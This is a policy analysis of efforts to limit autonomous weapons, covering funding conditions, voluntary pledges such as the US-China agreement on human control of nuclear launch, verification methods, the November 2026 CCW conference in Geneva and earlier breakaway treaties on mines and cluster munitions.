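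Publicity would help, but accounts differ on how much of it the plan would keep. Fouche writes that the council's reports would no longer automatically become public, while NHH says that the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them should be public. Both may be right, but a company that only receives a private warning would not appear on a list that others could copy. The government expects to present its own proposals in spring 2027, and parliament will probably vote in mid-2027.

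### Fewer consents and less reach

Conditions on funding and investment are easier to adopt than a treaty. An EU funding law needs a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, so one reluctant state cannot block it as it can at the CCW. In Norway, the finance ministry can amend the interim guidelines itself and could quickly add autonomous weapons to the list, though doing so without parliament's support would be unwise.

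These restrictions are also easy to undo. Norway replaced guidelines that had been in force since 2014 within three days of parliament's request. The European Defence Fund's rule applies to a budget that ends on 31 December 2027, and it will not bind the next programme unless lawmakers include it again. Lawmakers could then restore Parliament's original wording and remove "possibility", but governments that are rearming may prefer to drop the rule.

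The effect of a funding condition depends on how much a company needs the money. A start-up with a promising guidance module and no customers may redesign it to qualify for a European grant. A Ukrainian firm that sells such modules to an army at war has other income, and Russian state factories need neither European subsidies nor Norwegian shareholders. The US Congress could attach the same condition to a much larger budget, but it would bind only American programmes. Rearmament reduces the pressure even on European start-ups, because a company that loses one grant can now find many other governments and investors eager to fund it.

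## Voluntary pledges among military powers

Governments can promise each other restraint without signing a treaty. Such pledges create no legal duty, so a president can make or drop one without asking the legislature. Since 2023 the United States, China and many smaller powers have made several about military AI. Most are too vague to stop any particular weapon. The clearest concerns the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which no government says it wants to hand to a machine. A pledge that required an army to give up something useful would be harder to keep, because each side would want to verify the other's compliance, and a drone's autonomy depends largely on software that outsiders cannot see.

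### What governments promised

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023 and finalized the text that November. By then 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, but China and Russia had not. Under its ten measures, states should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications", and train operators to resist automation bias. They should also test systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

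These commitments closely resemble Directive 3000.09, so the United States promised little beyond what its own policy already required. The declaration gives outsiders no way to check whether a state complies. It says that the people who build military AI should make their data and methods auditable, but only by their own country's defence personnel. Each government also decides what information to publish about its compliance.

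The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the US endorsement. It could loosen the directive considerably and still claim to honour the declaration, which sets no minimum level of human control.

The Netherlands and South Korea led a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), open to companies and researchers as well as states. More than 50 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the "Call to Action" from the 2023 summit in The Hague, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. More than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul. The United States was one of them, but China took part without signing, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

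Neither the United States nor China endorsed the third document, "Pathways to Action", from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, so US support for REAIM lapsed under the current administration. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states, including Ukraine, Turkey and three nuclear powers (Britain, France and Pakistan), but not Russia, India or Israel. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that delegates blamed some of the hesitation on tension between Washington and its European allies.

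As REAIM lost support, its advice became more practical. In Seoul, REAIM (2024) asked for "appropriate human involvement" in the use of military AI but didn't suggest how anyone would demonstrate it. In A Coruña, REAIM (2026) recommended audit trails, incident reports, digital forensics and clear procedures for investigations. It also listed factors in how much human involvement a task needs, including the operator's training and fatigue. But it left out the Seoul document's promise on nuclear weapons.

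In that promise, states agreed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France had already used this wording in a 2022 joint paper. The wording also appeared in the first version of the Political Declaration, but not in the final one.

China would not sign the Seoul text, but two months later it agreed to a similar statement with the United States alone. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published the statement in its own account of the meeting.

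China may have accepted the Lima sentence but not the Seoul promise because they differ in scope. "Informing" a decision includes the work of early-warning and intelligence systems, so the Seoul promise would require human involvement when software judges whether a radar track is a missile. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. China may also have preferred to deal with Washington directly.

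The current administration has not disavowed the Lima statement, and the agreement between Trump and Xi, as the administration later described it, would also cover a nuclear launch. The nuclear clause in the Senate's defence bill would write the American side of the promise into law.

### Why a nuclear promise is easier

Every nuclear-armed state has reason to fear launching its weapons by accident. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. A machine with the authority to retaliate might have started a nuclear war.

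Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a pledge between just two of them matters, and a complete agreement would need few signatures. These states also give up very little by promising to leave launch decisions to humans. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, which leaves a leader a few minutes to decide, and submarines can retaliate even if the leader waits. Leaders also have a selfish reason to make the promise, since a machine that could launch on its own would take away their most important power. They would probably keep the decision for themselves without any pledge, which is why they can make this one without inspectors.

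Even so, nuclear-armed states have resisted anything firmer. A commission that REAIM set up had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, but the A Coruña document does not mention one. RSIS is not surprised, because such states want no conditions on their arsenals, and notes that in 2025 all of them voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. This reluctance cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States had accepted the sentence in Seoul. These governments seem willing to announce a policy but not to be bound by it.

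Russia has made no comparable promise. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026). Russia could join the Lima promise in those talks, and all three countries would give up almost nothing.

Few other limits on autonomy have all of these advantages, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people has none. Dozens of states and many armed groups could build such weapons, an accident would mostly kill civilians or people on the other side, and armies at war want to attack infantry. A rule that a drone must stop searching when it loses its radio link would handicap armies even more under heavy jamming.

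A rule for peacetime encounters is more promising. The United States and China could agree that their uncrewed ships and aircraft will not fire on each other's forces without a person's order, except to shoot down incoming missiles. Both fear a war that begins with a mistake near Taiwan, and few other navies would have to join. They would lose almost nothing, since neither wants a machine to open fire in peacetime. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable deal in 1972 to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. But the rule would lapse once a war began, when armies most want to delegate the use of force.

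### The US–China dialogue since September

Washington and Beijing already have talks in which they could negotiate such a rule. In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise another exchange in or by November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

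Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks contains this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In Beijing's more general version, Xi wants the two countries to cooperate so that AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

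Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would contain or give a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). When NBC asked what they would involve, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

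Even if both sides keep the understanding as Bessent described it, it may restrict very little. He said that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved". A general who sends 500 autonomous drones to search an area is involved in launching them. The understanding would usefully forbid machines from starting a war by themselves, but it would not stop them from choosing whom to kill during one.

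Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are defined limits on which decisions humans must make. He added that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The Pentagon wants the same, so neither military has much reason to ask for a precise text.

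The incident channel could be more useful, though neither announcement specifies whether it covers military accidents. If a software fault made an American drone fire on a Chinese ship, a quick message might persuade Beijing not to treat the shot as an attack. But Beijing would have to believe the message, and the two governments trust each other less on technology than their presidents' friendly meeting suggested. Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

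### When restraint pays

A simple calculation shows how reliable the checks on a pledge to limit real weapons would have to be. Suppose two rivals promise to keep a certain function out of their drones, and assign invented values to the outcomes. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state. A state that cheats undetected gets 4 because it has an advantage in battle, but a state that is caught gets 2 because its rival responds by building the same weapon. If *p* is the probability of detection, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p* on average. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*p*, so *p* must be at least 0.5.

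The detection rate needed to deter cheating depends heavily on the payoff from cheating undetected. If that payoff were 3.1, as might be true of automated nuclear launch, a 9% chance of detection would be enough. If it were 6, as it might be for an army that is losing a war, inspectors would need to catch 75% of violations.

The model's most important omission is the fear that the rival will cheat. In the model, the rival keeps its promise. Suppose instead that a state gets 1 if it holds back while its rival cheats, and that each gets 2 if both cheat. A state that expects its rival to cheat should then cheat too, however good the inspectors are. Detection still helps indirectly, by giving each side reason to expect the other to comply.

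The model also assumes that the rival will respond to cheating. Governments often only protest when another state breaks a promise. If a state could cheat, be caught, and still expect a payoff of 3.5, no amount of inspection would make restraint the better choice. False accusations also raise the threshold. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest state a fifth of the time, and its rival responded as if the charge were true, *p* would have to be at least 0.6.

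The longer a state violates the pledge, the more likely it is to be caught. An inspectorate with a 10% chance of exposing a violation each year has a 65% chance of exposing it within ten years. But the violator has the weapon in the meantime, and a war could begin and end before inspectors find out.

Finally, the calculation treats each state as a single decision-maker. In Ukraine, frontline units fit their own guidance modules, so a government could break its pledge without deciding to. Its rival could not easily tell such a breach from deliberate cheating.

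### Checking what a drone can do

Older arms control relied on things that inspectors could count. Satellites photographed missile silos, and the New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year to check the numbers. Autonomy cannot be counted this way because it depends on software. The same drone may wait for a pilot's command or search on its own, and a software update can change which it does after an inspection.

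The wording of a pledge affects how easily inspectors can prove a violation. If states promised that their drones would be unable to select targets, a single drone with the forbidden software would be proof. If they promised only not to use that ability, as the Pentagon does when it exempts a weapon based on its intended use, inspectors would have to prove what commanders intended. But a ban on the ability itself would also cover many drones whose owners do keep a pilot in charge, so more governments would refuse it.

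**Inspection** would have to be much more intrusive than anything states have offered. REAIM suggested voluntary visits to "facilities or centres of excellence, where feasible and consistent with national security", which would let officers meet but not examine the inside of a weapon. Armies have good reason to keep the software secret, because a rival that learned how a drone recognises a tank could disguise its tanks. A neutral laboratory could reduce that risk by testing the behaviour of sample drones without copying their code. If 5% of a country's drones had the forbidden function, the laboratory would need to test 14 drones chosen at random to have an even chance of finding one. But a state could pass the test with compliant software and install the forbidden version afterwards.

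Hardware is harder to swap than software. Engineers could build a circuit that keeps the warhead unarmed until an encrypted command arrives, and an inspector could test whether the weapon works without the command. Heavy jamming would block the command and disable the drone, so no army would accept the circuit for millions of cheap FPV drones. It makes more sense for armed uncrewed ships, which are expensive, few in number and easy to find for a second inspection.

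**Tamper-resistant records** could show what happened in a particular attack. Software can give each log entry a digital fingerprint that also depends on the previous entry, so altering one entry changes every later fingerprint. A state could send each mission's last fingerprint to a neutral body immediately and keep the log itself secret. If investigators later demanded the log, they could use that fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

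This method proves only that the record has not changed since the state sent the fingerprint, not that it was true or complete when the software wrote it. A drone could log an approval that no operator gave, or a state could fly some missions with no log at all. Records are therefore most useful to a state that has complied and wants to prove it, for example after an accident that its rival suspects was deliberate.

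**Investigation after an incident** needs no permission in advance, at least when the wreckage lands on the victim's side. Investigators can identify the processors, and sometimes the software, in drones that crash or fail to explode. They can also compare the time of a strike with records of jamming. If the operator's link failed before the target came into view, the machine must have selected the target. If the link failed afterward, a pilot may have locked onto the target first, and the strike would look the same whether the pilot or the machine selected it.

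A state can dismiss one suspicious strike as a malfunction. Investigations can still deter cheating if a country uses the weapon often, because each attack gives the other side more evidence. But if a country saves the weapon for the first day of a major war, there are no earlier attacks to investigate.

These methods would work best together on the rule for peacetime encounters. A shot at a ship is hard to hide, so the two governments would only need to establish whether a person had ordered it. The navy responsible could send its vessel's log over the incident channel, and the other side could check it against a fingerprint already held by a neutral body. The United States and China would have to agree on that procedure before the first shot, because neither is likely to trust a log that the other produces afterwards.

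## The 2026 Geneva conference and the consensus rule

Unlike a pledge, a treaty binds the states that join it. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and a clear majority wanted to. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the CCW decides by consensus, so the conference gave its experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It left open whether that instrument would be legally binding.

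### From the first talks to the experts' text

The CCW's main text mostly sets out procedures. The limits on particular weapons are in five protocols, and each state chooses which to join but must join at least two. The parties last restricted the use of a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the protocol on landmines. Their most recent protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

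States first discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW in 2014. Two years later they created the Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every party. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* recounts that in 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles did not define the weapons or forbid any. In 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The mandate left the nature of the instrument open, so states that opposed a treaty could take part without committing to one.

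Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, drafted the elements and revised them during 30 days of formal meetings over three years. States that wanted a treaty supported his draft. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In a paper for the 2025 annual meeting, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) again offered to negotiate on that basis and argued that negotiators could settle the remaining disputes. By September 2026 most of the CCW's parties supported negotiations.

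WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that Belgium warned the group in March 2026 against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs. The group did much of this anyway in its last session. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch proposed on the final evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The experts adopted their report early on 5 September, under the official date of 4 September.

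### What the experts agreed

The report's main achievement is a definition of such weapons, which the group had failed to agree on for a decade. The definition covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, and cause loss of life by doing so. Because the definition depends on what a weapon can do, one built to destroy trucks presumably counts if it could kill the driver.

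In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Exeter law professor Aurel Sari examines the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, like a launcher and its missile. The new wording can also cover a looser network, in which one sensor finds a vehicle, a separate program identifies it and the nearest drone attacks. Such a network might count as an autonomous weapon only some of the time, depending on what is connected. States might then have to review software that is not itself a weapon, and Sari doubts it is clear whether they intended this.

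The text requires "control and human judgment" so that attacks comply with the law. ThePrint reported that the draft discussed earlier in the year proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". In the new word order, "human" describes only the judgment, so a government could argue that software may exercise some of the control. Nobody is known to have made that argument yet. At a meeting the following week, Italy said that people can exercise both control and judgment directly or indirectly, and indirect control could mean only the limits a commander sets before launch.

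The draft's language on legal reviews became firmer during the year. In January, several observers complained that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). By the last evening, the paragraph on legal reviews used the word "must". Turkey immediately stated for the record that "must" only restates whatever obligations each state already has.

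### What the last session removed

The draft that went into the session would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires, and would have required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final version omits both provisions. It also omits references to ethics, a duty to repeat the legal review after modifying a weapon, and a requirement that a person authorise any material change to the weapon's mission or targets. Human Rights Watch adds that this version covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions covered all international law. That leaves out human rights law, which limits how police may use the same weapons.

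The loss of the rule on mission changes may matter most in practice. Suppose an army sends a munition to find rocket launchers, but it finds none and its software switches to attacking the trucks that supply them. The earlier draft would have required a person to approve the switch. Under the final text, the army can argue that the trucks were lawful targets and that the commander exercised judgement when launching the munition.

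Existing law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit, so deleting a prohibition from a non-binding text does not make the weapon legal. Panama reminded other states that the report cannot be read as overriding that law. But existing law does not specify how predictable a machine has to be, and the group had tried to specify this in the deleted paragraphs. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington sought flexibility in several areas, including human judgement.

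### The two-tier approach and the ICRC's version of it

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France and Spain said in September that the experts' text follows this approach, but Cuba complained that it does not. Both descriptions are defensible, because the text contains both prohibitions and regulations, but its prohibitions largely repeat those already in humanitarian law.

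The ICRC would include in that tier both the unpredictable weapons that the draft had covered and any autonomous weapon that attacks people, which it defines as one "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned such mines. The comparison is deliberate, since a mine also kills whoever comes near. Besides the danger to surrendering soldiers, the ICRC warns that police forces and armed groups could get hold of autonomous weapons that attack people.

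In the second tier, the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The December 2025 draft by In den Bosch still contained this limit, but he had dropped it by July, before the last session began.

The Hornet, the Ukrainian drone that attacks supply vehicles far behind the front, shows the difference. Supply trucks are military objectives only because of how an army uses them. If the Hornet selects trucks by itself, the ICRC's rule would forbid this, while the experts' text would leave the question to Ukraine's own lawyers. The ICRC's version would protect civilians much better, but it would also take away a weapon that Ukraine finds useful. Governments that are at war or expect to be will notice that loss.

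### Five days in November

The treaty's supporters came to the Review Conference with timetables for negotiating it. On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, Italy, Brazil, Mexico, France and Germany, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*, describes an Irish-led plan for 25 days of negotiation in 2027, almost as many days as the experts had been given in three years. At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

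Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a slower version, a binding protocol by 2028, while about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports international law, and wants a treaty. His account of the following days is the most detailed available.

A procedural dispute took up the whole of Monday, 16 November. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, which kept the conference from adopting an agenda. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, was still looking for a solution six hours after he halted the meeting. Russia's delegate promised "full, positive and constructive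 support". Campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid public criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine.

Russia had done this before, at the CCW's annual meeting in 2024. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, so the states met informally. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will records that the 2025 meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

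By Thursday evening the main proposal was full of square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they have not agreed on. It listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached.

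During the night the majority gave way step by step. It first offered an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then dropped the presumption. Around two in the morning the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three both phrases were gone. The conference ended just before five on Saturday, 21 November.

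### How much the final words allow

The loss of "negotiate" is mostly symbolic, because a mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty that the Assembly adopted in 2024. But the CCW experts' mandate calls only for an "instrument" rather than a convention, and that could be a protocol, a declaration or a list of good practices. The mandate also no longer commits them to include any prohibitions.

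The experts may recommend a legal form for the instrument, including a binding protocol, according to Anews. Thöni told reporters he still expects them to separate weapons that states can prohibit from those they can only regulate, Yeni Şafak reported in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the outcome a significant achievement, and Nakamitsu said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people will have to go elsewhere.

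Thöni and Nakamitsu have reason to present the conference as a success, just as campaigners have reason to express alarm. The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one, because the experts must now write an instrument rather than only list its elements, but it is a defeat compared with what most participants wanted. The conference also never reviewed how well states comply with the existing protocols, which is one of the main purposes of a review conference. Nakamitsu blamed the procedural disputes for that.

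### Who opposes a rule and who opposes a binding one

Russia opposes new rules of either kind. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said he hoped the experts' group would "remain a forum for discussions" and called talks in any other forum counterproductive, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia is using increasingly autonomous drones in its war, so any agreed limit would apply to weapons it may already use. A forum limited to discussion suits Russia better than no forum, because it gives other states less reason to start their own.

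The United States is more willing to accept a written text. Its delegate praised the definition and the paragraphs on human control, and asked for several years of work, more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and a voluntary exchange of information about how states apply the law. The United States prefers national guidelines to binding rules. A non-binding text that resembles Directive 3000.09 would require almost no change from it, but a binding one would restrict an administration that has ordered the directive rewritten. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that the United States wanted any negotiations to take five years.

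Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for the outcome in November and says both weakened the text during the week. But he attributes specific objections in the last hours only to Russia. It is unclear whether the United States would have blocked the two o'clock text on its own, and it never had to decide.

In a short statement in September, Israel welcomed the experts' report, stressed that the report does not prejudge the nature of any outcome, and said it was ready for more discussion. Israel makes and exports loitering munitions such as the Harpy, so it has commercial as well as military reasons for caution. Turkey, another drone exporter, was blunter, telling the experts that their work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

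India asked for more time to deliberate. Its delegate called the agreed elements a strong and balanced foundation, but warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research, and said that states "inhabit different security realities". India has tense borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and probably does not want to give up a technology before it knows how useful it will be. India also suggested that states compare how they apply the elements at home, which leaves room for rules as long as they develop slowly and each country implements its own.

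China has avoided taking a clear position. In September it supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone. In October it abstained on a General Assembly call for negotiations, which 163 states supported and five, including Russia, the United States and Israel, opposed. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". As long as Russia objects, China can sound favourable to rules without having to accept any.

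The treaty's supporters do not all want the same thing either. Austria wants common rules soon, and Brazil ruled out another mandate limited to discussion. The Philippines said the great powers should not treat the subject as mainly theirs. Norway and Switzerland want a binding instrument but would accept one that mixes binding and non-binding parts, and France was open to any mandate that could win consensus. South Africa called for negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW. Britain did not join the 50-state call and spoke of finding "broad support".

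These differences leave some room for a bargain. Transformer argues that the debate has suffered from treating a binding treaty as the only alternative to doing nothing. Washington might accept a detailed non-binding text, and procurement offices could copy its clauses into contracts. The text would not satisfy Moscow if it contained real limits, and treaty supporters fear it would become an excuse never to negotiate a treaty. That fear is reasonable, since the 2019 principles were also supposed to be a first step and no treaty has followed.

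### What a veto does to 128 states

A decision passes by consensus if no party objects. Suppose each of the 128 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal. The chance that none would object is 0.99^128, or about 28%. If each party's chance of objecting were 0.1%, the chance of consensus would rise to about 88%.

Governments follow their allies and share interests, so their objections are not independent. Suppose two states would each block a proposal half the time. If they decide separately, the proposal survives 25% of the time, but if they always act together, it survives 50% of the time. Consensus is therefore more achievable than the first calculation suggests when the likely objectors think alike and one concession can satisfy them all.

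By the same logic, wide support achieves almost nothing against one firm objector. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate grew from 42 to 76, which changed the mood of the talks but left Russia able to veto an agreement. If Russia is certain to object, the chance of agreement is zero however many allies it has. A government that dislikes a proposal but wants to avoid blame can also wait for another state to block it.

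The threat of a veto also shapes a text long before any state uses the veto. In September, the experts needed every state's agreement by a midnight deadline, which they could extend, so they removed provisions that most of them supported. The states with the least to lose from failure could hold out longest. Russia did not share the supporters' fear of going home without a text after three years.

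The experts still have to agree on an instrument and then on its legal form, and a meeting of all the parties then has to adopt it. If each step had a 50% chance of success, all three would succeed one time in eight.

Under Article 8 of the CCW, which Panama mentioned in September, any party may propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference on it if a majority agrees. With 70 of 128 parties in favour of negotiations, supporters may already have that majority. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states did the original convention. Supporters could therefore force formal talks to begin and still be unable to conclude them.

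### The case for keeping the rule

Singapore made the argument for consensus most clearly in September, when its delegate said that a binding treaty would be the gold standard but could hardly be effective without the states that develop and operate these weapons. India and South Korea also want the major military powers to take part. If those powers could be outvoted, they would probably leave or send junior diplomats to read out prepared statements. Consensus can also be defended on principle, because states are sovereign and a majority with no enemies on its borders should hesitate before outlawing a weapon that a threatened country relies on.

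Consensus has also led Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel to accept the same definition, along with a statement that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. A majority vote would have produced a stronger text, but these governments could have ignored its definition because they had not agreed to it. They will find it harder to reject wording their own delegates approved, even in a non-binding report. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers, also adopted by consensus, shows that the method can produce a binding prohibition when the major powers have little to give up.

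A state can take part in talks without accepting a limit. Russia took part in every stage while its armed forces developed more autonomous drones. Protocols bind only the states that join them, so Russia could have let the others negotiate one and stayed out. Instead it blocked the mandate for everyone, presumably because a protocol would put pressure even on states outside it, for instance if buyers, allies or courts treated it as the normal standard. Sovereignty is therefore a better argument for letting a state refuse a rule than for letting it stop others from making one.

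Singapore's argument is strongest for weapons that only a few powers can build. Dozens of states, however, can put recognition software on a cheap drone, and a rule among most of them would cover many future users even without Russia. That rule would still not protect Ukrainians from Russian drones, and a treaty without the states doing most of the fighting would miss most of the present danger. The value of consensus therefore depends on whether Russia and the United States would ever accept a limit that requires them to give something up, which neither has done in twelve years of talks.

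### What would count as progress by 2028

The earliest sign will be whether the experts' sessions in 2027 open on time, with observers present and more than the ten days a year they had before. If they do, the objectors are at least letting the work proceed. Another day lost to arguing over the agenda would suggest that Russia sees the two years as a way to stall.

A complete draft of an instrument should exist by the end of 2027. Its most telling part will be its treatment of reviews for modified weapons. The United States said the experts needed more time on this subject, so agreement on it would show that the request was sincere. A useful clause would specify which changes require a new review, such as adding a class of target or letting the weapon operate where civilians live. If the draft only calls for reviews "as appropriate", the extra time will have achieved nothing on this subject.

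A second test is whether any army would have to change a weapon or the way it uses one. The munition that searches for two hours would be a good test case. The draft passes if it requires the munition's user to limit the search to a time and area in which commanders can foresee the effects, or if it restores the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can foresee. A non-binding instrument that passes this test would be worth more than a binding protocol that only repeats humanitarian law, because the protocol would require nothing that states are not already obliged to do.

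The legal form is the last thing to watch, since states will probably put off that argument as long as they can. A binding protocol by November 2028 would be a clear success, but it is unlikely unless Russia's position changes, perhaps after the war in Ukraine ends. A recommendation for a protocol with binding and non-binding parts would still be an advance on the 2026 mandate, but a further extension would not, even if delegates again called it an achievement. Supporters would do better to judge the draft at the end of 2027 than to wait for the final session, because they would then have a year left to prepare negotiations in a forum where Russia cannot block them.

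## A treaty made without the major military powers

Governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017 by leaving forums where a single state could block a treaty and negotiating one elsewhere. The United States, Russia and China have joined none of these treaties. In March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the CCW expert talks on autonomous weapons, said some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the talks failed to reach agreement, ThePrint reported. The November conference then gave the experts until 2028 to write an instrument that might not be binding, so those countries have to decide whether to wait.

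### How the three bans came about

The mine ban followed a disappointing CCW conference much like the one in 2026. In May 1996 the parties tightened their protocol on landmines but left anti-personnel mines legal. That October Canada invited sympathetic governments to a meeting in Ottawa. At the end, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to come back in December 1997 to sign a ban, though they had not yet agreed on a text. A core group of smaller states shared the work. Austria wrote the draft, and Norway hosted the final talks in Oslo.

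The rules at the Oslo negotiations let two-thirds of the states adopt the treaty over the objections of the rest. The United States took part and asked for several changes, including an exception for mines in Korea. The other states refused, and the United States could not block the text, so it did not sign. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed the treaty.

Campaigners had spent years collecting evidence from the field. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations founded in 1992, brought survivors to meet diplomats. ICRC surgeons described the amputations they performed, and the ICRC estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. The ICRC also had a retired British combat engineer study 26 conflicts. He concluded that anti-personnel mines had limited military value, so generals could no longer simply assert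 that they needed them.

Cluster munitions took a similar route. In November 2006 another CCW conference declined to start negotiations, and Norway invited willing states to Oslo. Israel had fired large numbers of these weapons into southern Lebanon that summer. One type of bomblet it used had a self-destruct device meant to keep the failure rate below 1%, but researchers who examined the strike sites estimated that the rate was nearer 10%. Manufacturers' test results had been a main argument for regulating the weapons instead of banning them.

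In February 2007, 46 states set a deadline of the end of 2008 for a treaty banning cluster munitions. Only states that endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban could take full part in the last round of negotiations, in Dublin. This requirement kept out governments that would only have come to obstruct. The 107 states in Dublin adopted the text in May 2008. Adoption required a two-thirds majority, so 36 states would have had to vote against the text to block it. Britain had wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions, but its prime minister, Gordon Brown, gave them up during the conference.

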